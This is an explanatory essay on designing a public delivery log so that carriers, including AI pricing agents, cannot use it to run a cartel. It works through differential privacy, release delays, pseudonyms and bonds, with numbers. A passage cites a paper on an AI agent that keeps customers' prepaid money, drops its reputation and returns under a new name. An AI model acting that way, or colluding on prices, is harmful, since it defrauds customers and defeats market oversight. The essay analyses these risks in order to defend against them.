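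All these rules work better when a large part of the market is outside the cartel. Suppose three independent carriers also contribute to the total, and each makes between 500 and 1,500 deliveries a week. After the four loyal carriers subtract their own jobs, the remainder still includes the independents' deliveries, and variation in those could hide the fifth carrier's extra thousand in many weeks. But the operator can't count on this, because the log doesn't show which carriers are independent.

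## Adding random noise to the records

An operator that can't rely on independent carriers to obscure a total can add a random number to it before publishing. Differential privacy measures how much this hides. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 as a mathematical limit on how much one person's or one event's data can change the probability of any published output. Large technology companies and the Census Bureau already use it, according to NIST, the American standards institute. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how to judge vendors' claims about it.

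### The inequality and the Laplace mechanism

Let D and D′ be two versions of a log that differ in one protected item, such as a single delivery. A publishing method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + γ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one delivery can make any published result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. The second number, γ, allows for a small chance of a bigger leak and can be zero.

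For a count, an operator can meet this limit with the Laplace mechanism. The operator first works out the sensitivity, the most that the protected item can change the count, and then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale, which sets how quickly it falls, is the sensitivity divided by ε. If the true count changes by the sensitivity, the curve shifts by that amount, and its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The noise's standard deviation is about 1.41 times the scale.

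This protection holds even if readers know every other record. If four loyal carriers subtract their own jobs from a noisy total, they get the fifth carrier's figure plus the noise.

### Why private signals undermine collusion

*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) applies the inequality to repeated games. The protected item is one player's action in one period, and the output is the signal that players receive about that period. Folk theorems in economics show that patient players can sustain a huge range of outcomes, including honest trade and cartels. The paper proves that sufficiently private signals eliminate most of these outcomes.

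Suppose payoffs in each period run from 0 to 1, and let δ be the discount factor, which is the value today of 1 due next period. In every equilibrium, and in every period, the most a player could gain that period by switching to another action is

η = δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

If η is close to zero and everyone sees the same signal, players behave almost as they would if they met only once. When players see different signals, a similar result holds for a looser kind of one-shot equilibrium.

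The proof compares what a carrier gains from a price cut this week with what it loses later. Its rivals can punish the cut only by reacting to the signal, and privacy means the cut makes each signal only slightly more or less likely. Average future payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so this small change in probabilities can lower them by at most about ε + γ. The future counts δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the current week, so no punishment can deter a cut that gains more than η.

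The bound is much weaker when carriers are patient. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, δ is 0.998 for weekly decisions and δ/(1 − δ) is about 545. Suppose a carrier's weekly profit always lies between 0 and 100,000, so the 16,000 gained from the secret price cut is 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem then rules out the cartel price of 120 only if ε + γ is below about 0.0003. If one carrier can change the market total by 1,000 deliveries, Laplace noise that meets this limit has a standard deviation of about 4.8 million deliveries, in a market with 5,000.

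*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a tighter bound that averages the temptation to deviate over the whole game. It replaces the factor of 545 with roughly its square root, 23. The noise could then be about 200,000 deliveries, still 40 times the size of the market.

These bounds cover every possible cartel arrangement, and some arrangements fail with much less noise. Suppose the carriers learn about one another only from a total with noise at ε = 0.5 and can respond only with price wars. For the cartel to be worth having, false alarms must cost each carrier no more, on average, than the 20,000 a week it earns by colluding. A price cut makes any alarm at most 1.65 times as likely, so it raises that cost by at most 65 per cent, or 13,000. The carrier gains 16,000 from the cut, so cutting is profitable however long the price wars last.

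Compensation payments can still work despite the same noise. Suppose the log publishes a noisy job count for each carrier, and each carrier pays the others 16 per published delivery. The noise changes each carrier's payment by about 45,000 in a typical week, but these changes average out to zero. The price cutter still ends up with 16,000 a week on average instead of 20,000. A patient cartel can wait for the noise to average out, so adding noise doesn't make it safe to publish each carrier's job count.

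The theorem also requires that players learn little from their own results, and Pai and colleagues note that some games can't meet this condition. In the five-carrier market, the price cut takes 250 of each rival's 1,000 jobs, and noise in the log can't hide the loss. If 500 carriers shared the loss, each would lose only about two jobs.

### The same theorem removes honest trade

The proof applies to any conduct that depends on future rewards and punishments. Pai and colleagues say that private signals eliminate cooperative equilibria as well as harmful ones. If the log hides whether a carrier handled a sofa carefully, the carrier has no reason to take more care than benefits it on that job. A log with the same strong noise on every field might therefore prevent a cartel, but it would be useless to shippers.

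Sugaya and Wolitzky's results suggest a way to allow cooperation without enabling cartels. They divide the most information that a published signal can carry about the players' actions by the number of players. If the result is much smaller than the discount rate per period, the group can't cooperate. A single market price carries a limited amount of information however many firms there are, so each firm's share shrinks as firms are added. The share doesn't shrink when each seller has a separate rating, as on eBay and Airbnb, because every new seller adds a rating.

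Large cartels also monitor their members individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members and over 90 per cent of Canadian production. It tracks each producer's sales and can impound syrup, impose fines and ultimately seize farms. Their model suggests that the threat of a general price war would hardly work in a group that large, because the patience required of members grows exponentially with their number.

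A log can use this difference by publishing each carrier's punctuality score but only pooled figures for prices and volumes. The scores don't need to cover every job. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that "random auditing", which reveals each player's result only some of the time, provides close to the minimum information that large groups need to cooperate. This supports the earlier idea of judging carriers on a random sample of deliveries.

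### Protecting one job or one carrier

The inequality needs a definition of the protected item. Under *event-level privacy*, as NIST's glossary defines it, the protected item is one event, such as a single transaction. Agent-level protection, which computer scientists usually call user-level privacy, covers all of an agent's data. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) describes user-level privacy as the stricter of the two.

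Event-level protection suits punctuality well. One delivery changes a carrier's on-time count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 10 and a standard deviation of about 14, which is 1.4 percentage points over 1,000 jobs. Shippers can still tell a carrier that is on time for 97 per cent of jobs from one at 90 per cent. But a rival can no longer estimate how many jobs a carrier has by placing an order and seeing how far one late delivery moves the rate.

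A price cut is still visible through the same noise because it affects many jobs. An error of 14 can't hide a jump of 1,000 in the fifth carrier's job count. Averages also reveal the price. Suppose the log publishes the average of the fifth carrier's 2,000 prices, none of them above 200. One price can change this average by at most 0.1, so noise at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 1.4. An average of 118 might look like 120 in a single week, but averaging over ten weeks reduces the error to about 0.45.

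Agent-level protection hides both a carrier's price cuts and its reputation, because any given score must be almost equally likely to be published whatever the carrier did. Suppose a shipper uses scores protected at ε = 0.5, and its test wrongly rejects 3 per cent of reliable carriers. The inequality then limits the test to rejecting at most 5 per cent of unreliable ones. The earlier test on ten sampled deliveries wrongly rejected about the same share of reliable carriers but caught 85 per cent of very unreliable ones.

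Between the two is "w-event" protection, which *Continuous Release of Data Streams under both Centralized and Local Differential Privacy* (2020) describes as a compromise. It covers everything that happens within a window of w periods. A four-week window would hide a price cut that lasted a month but not one that lasted a year. It would also hide a month of bad service, so it can't separate prices from punctuality unless the operator treats the fields differently:

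| Published figure | What the noise protects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each carrier's on-time rate | One delivery | Shippers can compare established carriers |
| Market total or average price | One carrier's data for the whole period | Useful only in a large market |
| Each carrier's prices or job count | One delivery | Rivals can still see a sustained price cut |
| Each carrier's prices or job count | All of the carrier's data | Nobody learns anything useful |

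The last two rows are why an operator should withhold those fields entirely.

Even event-level noise hurts small carriers. After 100 jobs, an error of 14 jobs is 14 percentage points, too much to tell a good newcomer from a mediocre one. Raising ε to 1 cuts the error to 1.4 points, but one delivery can then make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. The operator could start with weaker protection and strengthen it as a carrier's record grows, or rely on samples until the carrier has completed 1,000 jobs.

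### How large the market must be

Suppose an operator wants to publish total deliveries without revealing whether any one carrier made 1,000 more or fewer. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2,000 and the standard deviation about 2,830, whatever the size of the market:

| Weekly deliveries in the market | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 57% |
| 50,000 | 5.7% |
| 500,000 | 0.6% |

A firm thinking of entering the five-carrier market would learn almost nothing from the published total, which could easily be 2,000 or 8,000. In the largest market, it would get a good estimate. The operator has to set the limit of 1,000 in advance and ignore any part of a carrier's change above it. If a carrier could change the total by 3,000, the same noise would protect that carrier only at ε = 1.5, and its conduct could make some results 4.5 times as likely.

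In a large market, an operator may not need to add much noise. In the version of Green and Porter's model that Pai and colleagues consider, a single firm's effect on the price is roughly inversely proportional to the number of firms, so ordinary randomness in demand hides each firm's conduct better as the number grows. The five-carrier market needs protection more, but enough noise to protect it makes the total useless.

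### Repeated releases use up privacy

An operator that keeps publishing needs a privacy budget, which is a cap on the total ε for one protected item. In the simplest calculation, the ε values of separate releases add up. If the operator publishes a weekly total and protects each carrier's weekly deliveries at ε = 0.5, the total for a carrier's whole year is 26. The inequality then allows some results to become about 200 billion times as likely, so it provides no meaningful protection.

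If a lasting price cut adds 1,000 deliveries to the market every week, one weekly total with an error of 2,830 is weak evidence of the increase. The average of 52 such totals has an error of about 390, which makes the increase fairly clear if demand is otherwise steady.

To keep the budget at 0.5 for the whole year, the operator would need 52 times as much noise in each weekly total, or about 147,000 deliveries. That is 29 per cent of even the 500,000-delivery market. Pai and colleagues quote a more careful calculation in which the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, in exchange for a small γ. With a γ of one in a million, this reduces the noise needed over 52 weeks by only about a quarter.

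Publishing one yearly total works much better. A carrier's lasting price cut could change that total by 52,000, so the total also needs noise of about 147,000. Because the large market makes 26 million deliveries a year, the error is again only 0.6 per cent.

For punctuality, the privacy budget depends on how often the log counts the same delivery. If each delivery appears in only one weekly count, new weeks don't weaken its protection. But a 12-month rate that the log updates every month counts each delivery 12 times, so keeping a delivery's total ε at 0.1 requires noise of about 170 jobs in each update. For a carrier with 52,000 jobs a year, that is only 0.3 percentage points of the punctuality rate.

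Readers can also reduce the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. If the log adds fresh noise each time, the average of 100 answers has a tenth of the error, so an error of 14 jobs falls to 1.4. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) calls this an averaging attack and describes a remedy called memoization, which means storing the noisy answer and repeating it each time. RAPPOR, which Google used in its Chrome browser according to *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023), uses memoization.

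Reusing stored noise can reveal how the data changed. *RAPPOR* (2014) states that memoization is fully effective over time only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. Suppose the log adds the same random 700 to a market total of 5,000 in June and 5,600 in July. It publishes 5,700 and 6,300, and anyone can subtract to find the exact increase of 600. The operator should therefore draw new noise for each period, publish that period's figure once and never recalculate it.

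Rivals can also influence the data between releases. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) distinguishes a data stream fixed in advance (oblivious) from one that an attacker can shape while watching the output (adaptive). A carrier that reads each release and then places test orders with a rival is shaping the stream adaptively, so a log needs protection that holds in that case.

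### Private reputation systems

*Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) argued that differential privacy suits reputation scores badly because a member can complete any number of transactions and check its score after each one, and because the existing methods added too much noise to be practical. The unlimited number of transactions is easy to handle for counts, since each job changes an on-time count by at most 1. Frequent score checks are a more serious problem, but the operator can avoid most of it by publishing scores monthly or yearly.

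*Sandi* (Durak, Laine and colleagues, 2024) is a reputation system for people who receive messages from strangers. A sender attaches a tag with its score, and the receiver can use the tag to report the sender. A central server updates scores once per period and hides the true number of reports with differential privacy, so that senders can't tell who reported them and retaliate. The privacy guarantee covers all the tags sent to one receiver in a period, which hides that receiver's reports but still lets many complaints lower the sender's score.

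A delivery log could protect shippers in the same way, though hiding a large customer would require more noise. If one shop can place 40 orders a year, hiding all its reports at ε = 0.1 requires noise of about 570 jobs, or 1.1 percentage points for a carrier with 52,000 jobs. Sandi reduces this problem by limiting how often a receiver can report the same sender.

Its server also has to prove to senders that the reports are real, so it can't invent any. It adds only negative noise, by leaving some reports out. A log like this would make every carrier look slightly more punctual than it was, but would never record a late delivery that didn't happen. Durak and colleagues assume that the server and the senders don't collude, because otherwise the server could manipulate scores and reveal who complained.

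Measured results are limited. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) added Laplace noise to combined user ratings, including a set of 1.5 million beer reviews. The noisy rankings were closer to the originals when ε was larger and when each score combined more ratings. That matches the arithmetic for large and small carriers, but beer rankings can't show how carriers would respond to being ranked. *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025) proves that the expected error in its reputation scores is proportional to the privacy noise. Neither result shows whether noisy scores keep agents honest.

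Proposals for AI agents have mostly postponed the question. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) leaves privacy-preserving evidence to future research. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent registries, makes each piece of feedback public and leaves scoring to outside services. Adding noise to those scores would protect nobody, because rivals could read the original feedback on the blockchain.

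## Delaying the release of records

An operator can publish exact figures after a delay instead of adding noise to them. A carrier that undercuts a cartel then earns extra profit for longer before the other members find out. The delay needed to make undercutting worthwhile depends mainly on how much the carrier values future profits.

### How long a cartel can wait

Suppose a price cutter earns x times its cartel profit until the log reveals the cut, after a delay of T years. It then earns nothing, because the others start a price war and never end it. Let r be the discount rate. A cartel profit of 1 a year is worth 1/r today if it lasts forever. The price cutter gets x a year for only T years, which is worth x(1 − e^(−rT))/r. Collusion therefore holds if

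e^(−rT) ≥ 1 − 1/x.

In the carrier example, the price cutter earns 36,000 a week instead of 20,000, so x is 1.8. A carrier that undercut the others by a penny and won all 5,000 jobs would earn nearly 100,000, which makes x about 5. To break the cartel, the delay has to be longer than this:

| Who sets the price | Discount rate | Cut to 118 (x = 1.8) | Cut that wins every job (x = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
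| A lasting firm | 10% | 8.1 years | 2.2 years |
| An agent that lasts a year on average | 110% | 269 days | 74 days |
| An agent that lasts a month on average | 1,210% | 24 days | 7 days |

A three-month delay is far too short to make the lasting firm undercut a cartel. The firm would gain 208,000 by cutting its price to 118 for 13 weeks, but it would then lose 20,000 a week forever, a loss worth about 10 million today. The 45-day rule for Agri Stats is even weaker, and RealPage's 12-month rule would be long enough only for the two kinds of short-lived agent.

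Frequent replacement of AI agents doesn't justify a short delay if the profit goes to the owner, as it usually does. A carrier that installs a new pricing agent every month but stays in business for decades still has a discount rate of about 10 per cent. The 24-day figure applies only if nobody cares what happens after the agent is gone.

Fast repricing also does little to stop a cartel from using delayed records. A three-month-old record still proves that an agent undercut the cartel's price, even if the agent reprices every minute and the record is a poor guide to its current price. The cartel needs only that proof to punish the agent, and fast repricing even lets the other members start a price war within minutes of reading the record.

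The calculation assumes that the log is the only way to detect a price cut. In the carrier example, the four loyal carriers lose a quarter of their jobs in the first week, and any shipper might mention the discount. If they find out in either of these ways after a month, delaying the log's release by eight years works no better than delaying it by three months. On the other hand, a cartel that can't keep up a permanent price war has a weaker threat, so a shorter delay would be enough to break it.

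### Why batches of noisy records can help a cartel

When records are exact, publishing them sooner makes collusion easier, as a lower interest rate does. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that the two have opposite effects when the records are noisy and the interest rate is low. A lower interest rate still helps partners cooperate, but reporting accumulated information sooner makes cooperation harder, so delaying the release of noisy records can help a cartel.

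Suppose the log publishes a noisy price signal for each week, and the carriers have no other information. The signal looks bad in 10 per cent of weeks when nobody cuts the price and in 50 per cent of weeks when one carrier does. If the log publishes the signal weekly and every bad signal starts a price war, a cut raises the chance of war by 40 percentage points. A war must then cost each carrier 40,000 to cancel out the 16,000 gained from a cut. But wars also follow 10 per cent of the weeks when nobody cuts, which costs each carrier an average of 4,000 a week.

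Now suppose that the log publishes two weeks together, and the carriers fight only if both look bad. This happens by accident 1 per cent of the time, or 5 per cent if one carrier cuts its price in one of the weeks. The war has to cost 400,000 to deter a cut. The average cost of accidental wars is still 4,000, but the carriers now bear it once every two weeks instead of every week:

| Weeks published together | Chance of war without a cut | Chance of war after a one-week cut | Cost of war needed | Average cost per week |
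|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4,000,000 | 1,333 |

The carriers couldn't use the two-week rule if they saw each signal immediately. After a good first week, they would know that no price war was coming and could safely cut their prices in the second. The delay keeps them from knowing this, so the threat of a single price war can deter them from cutting prices in either week.

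This works only for patient carriers, because the rare wars have to be so severe. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a carrier's future cartel profit is worth about 10 million, so it can lose 4 million in a war. A four-week batch under the same rule would require a loss of 40 million, which is more than the carrier has to lose. For an agent that lasts a month, future cartel profit is worth only about 86,000, so even the two-week rule fails.

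Noise and delay can therefore work against each other. An operator that adds noise to weekly prices and then publishes several weeks of them at once might make collusion easier for patient carriers.

### Random delays

Varying the delay, so that some carriers see a record before others, may not confuse a patient cartel. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, found that patient players can get around such differences by waiting to react until everyone has probably seen the record.

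In the simplest case, delays have a maximum, say 12 weeks. The carriers can then treat weeks 1, 14, 27 and so on as one game, weeks 2, 15, 28 and so on as another, and run 13 such games side by side. By week 14 everybody has seen the record for week 1, so each game works as it would without the delay, except that its rounds are 13 weeks apart, which makes future profit count for less.

A carrier that cuts its price in one week gains 16,000 and loses 20,000 in every later round of that game. The cut doesn't pay if profit 13 weeks away is worth at least 44.4 per cent of profit today, the same threshold as in the formula for exact records. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, profit 13 weeks away is worth 97.5 per cent of profit today. The figure is 76 per cent for an agent that lasts a year and 5 per cent for one that lasts a month, so only the agent that lasts a month would defect.

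Fudenberg and colleagues also allow delays with no upper limit and the occasional record that never arrives. They prove similar results for two players who see each other's actions almost perfectly, and for larger groups who see noisy public signals and can message one another. Honest traders can use the same strategies, so a random delay doesn't destroy a reputation system either.

All these results assume that each record states which period it describes. Fudenberg and colleagues note that it isn't clear how players would interpret undated signals if the expected behaviour changed over time. Vague dates might therefore disrupt a cartel more than random delays, but shippers need to know roughly how recent a record is.

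### Early reports and a late audit

Members of a cartel can tell each other their sales long before the records are released. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, asks why this helps them collude, since a member that cuts its prices could lie about its sales. In several cartels, members exchanged sales figures every month (every week in the vitamins cartel), but reliable figures became available only after about a year.

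In his model, true sales become public one period late. Sometimes all the customers prefer one seller, and sometimes there are no customers, so a seller that sells nothing can't be sure that a rival undercut it. When sales are uneven, the lucky seller has to report this and stay out of the market for several periods to make up for it. A price cutter that reports its sales honestly has to do the same. If it lies, the others find out from the true figures one period later and start a price war. Loyal members never lie, so this threat doesn't reduce their profits.

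Suppose the five carriers share a profit of 100,000 per period and value next period's profit at 94 per cent of this period's. Each carrier's choices are then worth:

| What the carrier does | Value today |
|---|---|
| Colludes forever | 333,000 |
| Takes the whole market for four periods, then earns nothing | 365,000 |
| Takes the whole market for three periods, then earns nothing | 282,000 |

Without early reports, a price cutter can go unpunished for three periods and usually a fourth, because a lucky carrier doesn't yet know that it was lucky, so it can't be expected to hold back. With early reports, a price cutter can go unpunished for at most three periods. In this example, the extra period determines whether the cartel can keep the full monopoly price.

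Spector chose his demand pattern to make the comparison possible, and he considers only arrangements that treat all sellers alike and use no random choices. His result also disappears if members can pay each other compensation. But he warns that verifiable data can support collusion even after a long delay, if competitors combine it with quick, unverified reports, and this applies directly to a log. Even a delayed log that published only an accurate market total could replace the auditors whom the citric acid cartel hired.

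### What the delay costs honest users

If records are released after three months, a new carrier that makes 1,000 deliveries a week will complete 13,000 before its first record appears. If the carrier is careless, the shippers who use it in that time will have to find out for themselves. The lag formula can also describe the carrier's temptation to cheat customers during the delay, with x as the profit from cheating them compared with the profit from serving them well.

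Suppose carelessness raises a carrier's profit by 25 per cent until shippers read about it and go elsewhere. For an agent that lasts a month, the threat of losing shippers would still deter carelessness with a delay of up to 49 days, but the agent would undercut the cartel if the delay were longer than 24 days. For an agent that lasts a year, the corresponding limits are 534 and 269 days. A delay between the two limits would therefore break the cartel and still keep carriers careful.

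The range of workable delays disappears if cheating customers pays better than undercutting the cartel. An agent that takes payment in advance and delivers nothing might easily earn five times its normal profit. If the agent operates for a month, a delay of more than seven days makes cheating more profitable than honest trading. The operator should therefore set a separate delay for each field and publish records of undelivered orders much sooner than market totals.

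Publishing ratings immediately isn't always best, though, because some are wrong. Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, studied the usual practice of updating a seller's profile after every rating. According to Smith School of Business' *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*, he found that where reporting errors are common, it can be better to wait for a few transactions and publish a summary. Combining ratings makes unfair punishment less likely, which gives sellers more reason to work hard. Sellers then cooperate more, and both buyers and sellers can gain. But a longer wait gives a fraudulent seller more chances to cheat, so the best interval depends on whether reporting errors or fraud is the bigger problem.

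A model by Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, shows how much a delay can help. One seller serves a different buyer in each period, and reports on its quality may arrive late. Let G be what the seller saves by being careless, as a fraction of its normal profit. Let p be the chance of a bad report after careful work, and q the chance after careless work. The best average profit the seller can sustain, again as a fraction of normal profit, is

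1 − G / [(1 + E)(q/p − 1)],

where E is the expected wait, in discounted periods, before any report arrives.

Suppose carelessness saves a carrier an amount equal to 40 per cent of its normal profit and raises the chance of a bad report from 5 to 25 per cent. If reports arrive immediately, a very patient carrier can sustain 90 per cent of its normal profit. It loses the rest because shippers sometimes punish it for bad luck. If every report is delayed by one period, it can sustain 95 per cent. If half the reports arrive immediately and half after two periods, the average delay is the same, but the carrier can sustain only 94.3 per cent. An operator that delays punctuality scores should therefore publish them on a fixed schedule.

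Dellarocas counts his interval in transactions, but in a log this would let rivals track a carrier's volume by counting updates to its profile. If a profile changed after every 100 jobs, the fifth carrier's would change 20 times instead of ten in the week of the secret price cut. A calendar schedule avoids this, but a small carrier's update then covers fewer jobs than a large one's, so chance affects it more.

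Shippers may not need many ratings to judge a carrier. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and estimated that buyers can identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time after 25 transactions, even though the ratings are biased. A carrier with 1,000 jobs a week completes 25 in a few hours, so a weekly update would reveal a bad carrier almost as soon as shippers could recognise it. A carrier with two jobs a week takes three months to complete 25, so a delay of a week or two hardly matters.

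Errors in the published history seem to matter more than its length. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* models a market where sellers differ only in how much effort they choose to make. Unfair bad ratings limit how well that market can work, and showing a longer history doesn't raise the limit.

### Laboratory tests

People don't always respond to delay as the theory predicts. In one experiment with noisy signals, subjects earned significantly more when they received the information without delay. Communication raised their earnings with or without the delay. Slowing the game down had no significant effect, so slow reactions probably don't explain the result.

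Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of interaction*, tested the effect of how often players can change their actions, which Pearce and colleagues had also analysed. Pairs of sellers repeatedly chose how much to produce. Theory predicted the most collusion at an intermediate frequency, because frequent changes let rivals respond quickly but also lead them to punish on too little evidence. The prediction held when the sellers could talk before each game. When they couldn't, they rarely colluded at any frequency. A publication schedule might therefore affect agents with a private channel differently from agents that can only read the log.

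Forgiveness may explain why people don't benefit from delay as much as the models suggest. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which public signals misreported each action 20 per cent of the time. In one version, the two players' signals always matched if both had acted alike, so a mismatch proved that they hadn't. In theory, lasting cooperation was possible in this version but not in one with independent errors.

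More than half the students used the mismatches sensibly, but cooperation was no higher than with independent errors, because students who couldn't be certain of a defection were more lenient. Bao and colleagues didn't test delays, but if players rarely punish a single bad signal, there are fewer unfair punishments to prevent by publishing signals in batches.

Language models may be less forgiving than students. In *CoopEval*, they usually punished a recent defection, though the records there were accurate. Releasing noisy records in batches might therefore help AI agents, including colluding ones, more than it helps students.

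### When an old price is still current

A rule that sets one age for all data treats a price for a single delivery like a price that binds both sides for three years. Suppose contracts of each length come up for renewal evenly through the year, and the log publishes all the prices in force on a certain date. When the log publishes them, this share is still in force:

| Contract length | After 45 days | After 3 months | After 12 months |
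|---|---|---|---|
| One delivery | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Six months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| One year | 88% | 75% | 0% |
| Three years | 96% | 92% | 67% |

An operator can avoid this by counting the delay from the end of the contract instead of the date of the record. The price in a three-year contract would then stay hidden until it no longer applied. Long contracts also make it harder for a cartel to punish a price cut, because rivals have to wait for renewals before they can win the customers back. But expired prices still prove past cheating, so even counting from the end of the contract doesn't meet the condition in the lag formula.

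Pricing models can learn from old records how a carrier sets its prices, as well as what it charged. Suppose two-year-old records show that the fifth carrier always charged 20 per cent more than its fuel and labour costs. If those costs are now 100 per delivery, a rival's model will predict a price of 120. A current quote of 118 would then look like a price cut, but without the old records the rival would have nothing to compare it with. The same records might show that the carrier offers discounts whenever its vans are half empty, so rivals would know when to watch it most closely.

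Patterns in a carrier's old pricing records remain useful to rivals until the carrier changes how it sets prices. A delay that hides current prices may therefore do little to stop rivals from predicting them. A new pricing agent might make years of data obsolete overnight, or it might have learned from the same data and behave much like the old one. The operator can't tell from the dates in the log whether the old records are still predictive.

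## Persistent pseudonyms and the cost of a new identity

An operator could also try to hide whose records the log contains by giving each agent a pseudonym, a stable name that doesn't by itself reveal who owns the agent. Shippers could look up the punctuality of a carrier called Heron without knowing which company runs it, and a cartel that saw Heron charging 118 wouldn't know whom to punish. But a reputation needs a name that lasts, and the longer a name lasts, the more clues rivals collect about its owner. A bad reputation also hardly matters if the owner can drop the name whenever it likes.

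### When new names are free

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much players lose when new names are free. Their model pairs players at random for the same trade as in Milgrom and colleagues' model. Here, a player who cheats an honest partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks like any other newcomer.

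Players with permanent names can sustain cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails if players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single case of cheating, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation across the whole market.

A more robust strategy makes newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers are honest with established players, who cheat them with probability q. Cheating anyone else gains a player 1, and this is what it costs to come back under a new name:

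- The player is still in the market next round with probability 1 − α.
- If it then meets an established player, which happens with probability 1 − α, it risks being cheated and ending up 2 worse off.
- If it meets another newcomer, it misses the chance to cheat that newcomer, which would have been worth 1.

The expected cost is q(1 − α)(2 − α), and it has to be at least 1. Each time an established player cheats a newcomer, the pair's combined gain falls from 2 to 1, so the market as a whole loses a fraction α/(2 − α) of the value of full cooperation:

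| Players leaving each round | Chance that an established player cheats a newcomer | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 69% | 11.1% |

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does much better. The loss is small if agents stay a long time, but it grows quickly if owners keep replacing them.

Dues take many forms. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and people trading game cards expected an unknown partner to send their cards first. Under the model, dues that benefit somebody are preferable. If a new carrier offers low prices, shippers gain what it gives up, whereas limiting it to tiny orders wastes its capacity.

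### What a fraudulent carrier would lose

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how an AI agent that is not tied to a verified owner can choose to sacrifice its reputation, keep the money customers entrusted to it and return under a new name.

Suppose that, in a market without a cartel, shippers pay 105 per delivery to a carrier with a good record and only 100, the cost of the delivery, to one without. A carrier with 1,000 jobs a week then earns a reputation premium of 5,000 a week. If shippers pay in advance, it can also take a week's orders, deliver nothing and save 100,000. When it returns under a new name, it earns no premium until shippers trust it again. Ignoring discounting, which matters little at 10 per cent a year, the fraud pays unless a new name costs at least this much:

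| Weeks until shippers trust a new name | Premium lost | Price of a new name |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 13 | 65,000 | 35,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0 |

Honest newcomers bear the same costs. A carrier with 20 jobs a week could steal only 2,000, but it would need 350 weeks of premiums to earn back a fee of 35,000. Friedman and Resnick make a similar objection to entry fees. In one of their examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy players. A fee would have to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating, but a poorer player can expect to gain at most 10 from taking part.

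A fee for a second name also has no effect on an agent that doesn't plan to return. A lasting firm that left the market would give up a future premium worth 2.6 million today. For an agent that lasts a month, that premium is worth about 21,500, so it would do better to take the 100,000 and leave.

A bond is a deposit that the operator can confiscate, and one of at least 78,500 would deter this agent. Friedman and Resnick point out that bonds need a central authority to decide who has broken the rules, but a log that records the outcome of disputes already has one. The bond can grow with the value of a carrier's undelivered orders, so small carriers deposit little. The operator should then publish only whether the bond is sufficient, because the amount would double in the week of the secret price cut and could reveal it.

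Long periods of distrust toward newcomers also help cartels. If five carriers collude at 120, a newcomer that charges 110 should take their customers, but it can't if shippers expect it to vanish with their money. Bonds let shippers trust newcomers sooner, which makes it harder for the cartel to keep its price.

### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is an intermediary that issues each person one pseudonym per "arena", such as a particular market, and never replaces it. Players distrust anyone without such a pseudonym, so everyone has a reason to use one. Newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, because they can't be cheats who have returned under a new name.

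The intermediary doesn't have to know which name belongs to whom. Suppose a carrier writes its new name on a sheet of paper, puts it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the carrier's real signature, confirms that the carrier has never had a name before and signs the sealed envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which the carrier takes out and shows to shippers. Cryptographers call the numerical version of this a blind signature.

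The intermediary could still guess the owner by watching which new name appears just after it signs. Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting for a random time before using the name. The delay works if many people join, but not if only one carrier enters the market all year.

### Fake customers

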